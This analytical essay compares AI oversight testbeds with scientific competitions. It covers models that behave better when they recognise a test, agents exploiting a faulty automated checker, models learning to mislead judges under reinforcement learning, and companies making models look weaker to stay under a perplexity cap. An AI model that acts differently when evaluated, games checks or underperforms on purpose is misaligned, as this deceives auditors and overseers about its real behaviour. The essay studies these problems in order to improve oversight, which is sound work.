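A trick takes about two years to spread in CASP, because it has to survive a round, appear in a published method and be copied, whereas the agents needed less than half an hour. Their case also shows that it is not enough for some participants to notice a fault, since the score kept rising while a quarter of the agents objected to it.

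### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a protein model or a translation, an AI model can behave differently if it works out that it is being tested.

Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it identifies a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never in scenarios it identifies as tests. If it identifies 95% of the test scenarios as tests, the measured rate will average 0.5%. A testbed with 500 scenarios would find two or three incidents on average, and would find none about 8% of the time. Adding scenarios would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 20 times too low.

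Signs that a model suspects it is being tested would not by themselves prove that a measurement is wrong. The model may consider the possibility without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may still act as it would elsewhere. Researchers could check this by comparing its behaviour in scenarios where it raised the possibility with its behaviour in those where it did not. In this example, though, the second group would have only about 25 scenarios, which leaves little to compare against, and these might differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

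The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and describes three activities that depend on oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's ability to recognise tests mainly threatens audits, because monitoring observes the model doing real work. The model may still suspect a test during monitoring, but monitoring captures how it behaves in the cases that matter.

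Competitions offer only a partial parallel to a model that acts differently when it is tested. Entrants always know that they are in a contest, but a CASP method is usually the same program before and after the deadline. The closest case is Meta's customised Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena, where it was enough to require that the tested and released versions be identical. No rule about versions will help when an identical model acts differently in a test.

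### How far the comparison with competitions goes

An oversight testbed most resembles a recurring competition in the outer loop, where researchers try methods, keep what scores well and publish it, as CASP teams do. Measurements on Kaggle and ImageNet show that people can reuse a large test set for years with little overfitting. A research group that compares a few dozen oversight methods on several thousand questions is therefore unlikely to overfit much to those particular questions.

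The inner loop is different because training can apply much more pressure than people do. A reinforcement learning run with 2,000 steps and 512 answers per step would produce about a million scores, roughly eight times the number of submissions to CASP in 2024, and the model would change after every step. Training can also reach behaviour that selection never would, since moving a model to a KL divergence of 50 by choosing among its answers would take about e⁵¹, or 10²², candidates for each question. This divergence shows that training against a judge is very different from picking the best of five protein models, but it is not a fair measure of harm across methods, as the different curves above show.

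Overfitting on Kaggle is mild partly because of human habits, such as ignoring tiny improvements. These habits don't constrain reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that no engineer would have proposed.

Competitions also get their answers eventually, when a laboratory publishes the protein structure or annotators read the translations. In sandwiching, experts provide the answers. The comparison fails for the tasks sandwiching is meant to prepare for, because no expert can check the results. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that it is hard to verify whether an oversight method works because, by definition, people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it. It adds that if a system trained with such a method appears to misbehave, the supervisor has to decide whether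 the system is wrong or has understood something that people have not.

Some answers, such as forecasts, can be checked once the outcome is known. A computer can check others, such as formal proofs that no mathematician would have the patience to read. The DeepMind agents show that automated checking works only as long as the checker has no fault that the agents can find. For advice on policy, security or the design of the next AI system, there may be neither a checker nor a clear outcome.

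Success in sandwiching therefore supports a narrower conclusion than success in CASP, where good methods have predicted real structures of the kind biologists want predicted. An oversight method that succeeds in sandwiching has worked on tasks that experts could already judge, and someone has to argue separately that it will continue to work on tasks they can't judge.

### A limit that rewards looking weak

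In all the contests so far, entrants wanted to score well, but in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a use for a metric that could make companies want to score badly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

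Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token (a word or part of a word) of a text with N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. A lower loss means better prediction. The metric is concrete and does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) acknowledges that it can also forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

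Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki, and objected that loss does not register the second stage, reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
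|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly infers from OpenAI's graph that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from elsewhere.

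*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict the capability index from the base model's loss and the release date. At the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best such models improved by 13.3. That is 52% of the full rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. The slowdown may also be smaller, because nobody had capped perplexity when these models came out, and a company under a cap would move people and computing power to the stages it could still improve.

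The other objection is that companies could game the perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. They say that anyone would spot this trick but that subtler versions probably exist. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a company could worsen its model's perplexity at almost no cost without making the model weaker.

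The weakness arises because a single item can add a penalty of any size to log-loss. Whitehill used the same property to read labels from Kaggle scores. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one correct token in every thousand, its loss would rise by about 0.02, which would be most of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the same units.

One advantage of the reversed incentive is that companies would have good reason to keep test items out of their training data. On an ordinary leaderboard, a company gains if test items leak in. Under a cap, the same leak would lower its loss and bring it closer to the limit. A cap would therefore make overfitting to the test set less of a worry but metric gaming more of one.

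Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could prepare a shared dataset, which would also stop companies from choosing the text on which they look weakest. To detect gaming, auditors would read the training code and data, and might briefly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Contest organisers similarly read the winning code. But it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

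The cap could also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan is concerned about this because he sees a greater risk there of behaviour people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If companies made this shift, a limit on one metric would increase the pressure to optimise many others that nobody has examined as closely.

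Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They expect people to notice serious gaming and tighten the standard, and they think a limit that misses half the problem is incomplete but still useful. That seems right if the limit is a first step, but it would be a mistake to treat staying below it as evidence that a company's model is safe.

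Kaplan would place outside auditors inside the companies and add three measures: capability after all training, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but a cap on any of them would create the same incentive to look weak. A capability test also depends on the model doing its best, so whether the model recognises the test would matter more than it does for perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also recommends watching how much of the development work AI does, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as model performance.

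### Rotating judges, fresh items and expert checks

Changing the judges helps only with errors that are peculiar to individuals. Suppose 40% of the variance in judges' errors comes from mistakes that they all tend to make. Averaging ten judges leaves

0.4 + 0.6/10 = 46%

of the variance, and even a thousand leave just over 40%. A model trained against a changing panel has little to gain from one member's quirks, but it can still learn the mistakes that all of them share.

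The evidence suggests that different judges share a substantial part of their weaknesses. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the human judges did not supply the training reward, yet the models misled them more often after training. In machine translation, systems that had optimised one learned metric kept an advantage when they were scored with a related one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that AI judges may have hidden biases or be exploited by more powerful models, so replacing people with a panel of models would not obviously be safer. Rotation should work best when the judges differ in kind, for instance a programmer, a set of automatic tests and a user, because they are less likely to miss the same problems.

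An oversight testbed needs fresh items and hidden labels to limit overfitting. New arithmetic questions showed that some language models had partly memorised the old ones, and AI agents on Kaggle tasks did better when researchers hid the labels from them. But the over-optimisation curve doesn't depend on reusing questions. A program that picks the best of 10,000 answers to a new question is still relying on the proxy far beyond the point where it can be trusted. New questions in a familiar format may also be just as easy to recognise as tests. Items taken from real use would be harder to recognise, but experts would have to establish the right answers afterwards.

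Held-out expert checks come closest to a remedy because they can reveal a gap between the judges' score and the truth, but detecting over-optimisation early takes far more ratings than detecting it once it is serious. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, suppose that experts' ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. To distinguish the quality at 147 candidates from the quality at 10,000 by two standard errors, researchers would need about 230 ratings at each point. To detect the much smaller fall between 147 and 1,000 candidates, they would need about 3,700 at each point.

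The expert checks also have to stay out of training, because a model rewarded for the experts' approval could learn to exploit their weaknesses too. More slowly, researchers who see every expert result will start choosing methods that suit those experts and items. They could limit this by revealing only whether a new method clearly beats the best so far, as the Ladder algorithm does, and by keeping a second expert-checked set for a single final test.

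Even if a testbed's experts are always right, rewarding a model only for correctness may not help non-experts recognise its correct answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models rewarded only for correctness gave better answers, but people were no more inclined to accept them. A supervisor who has no expert to consult needs answers that are both correct and possible to check, so a testbed would have to score separately how often the model is right and how often a non-expert can tell whether it is.
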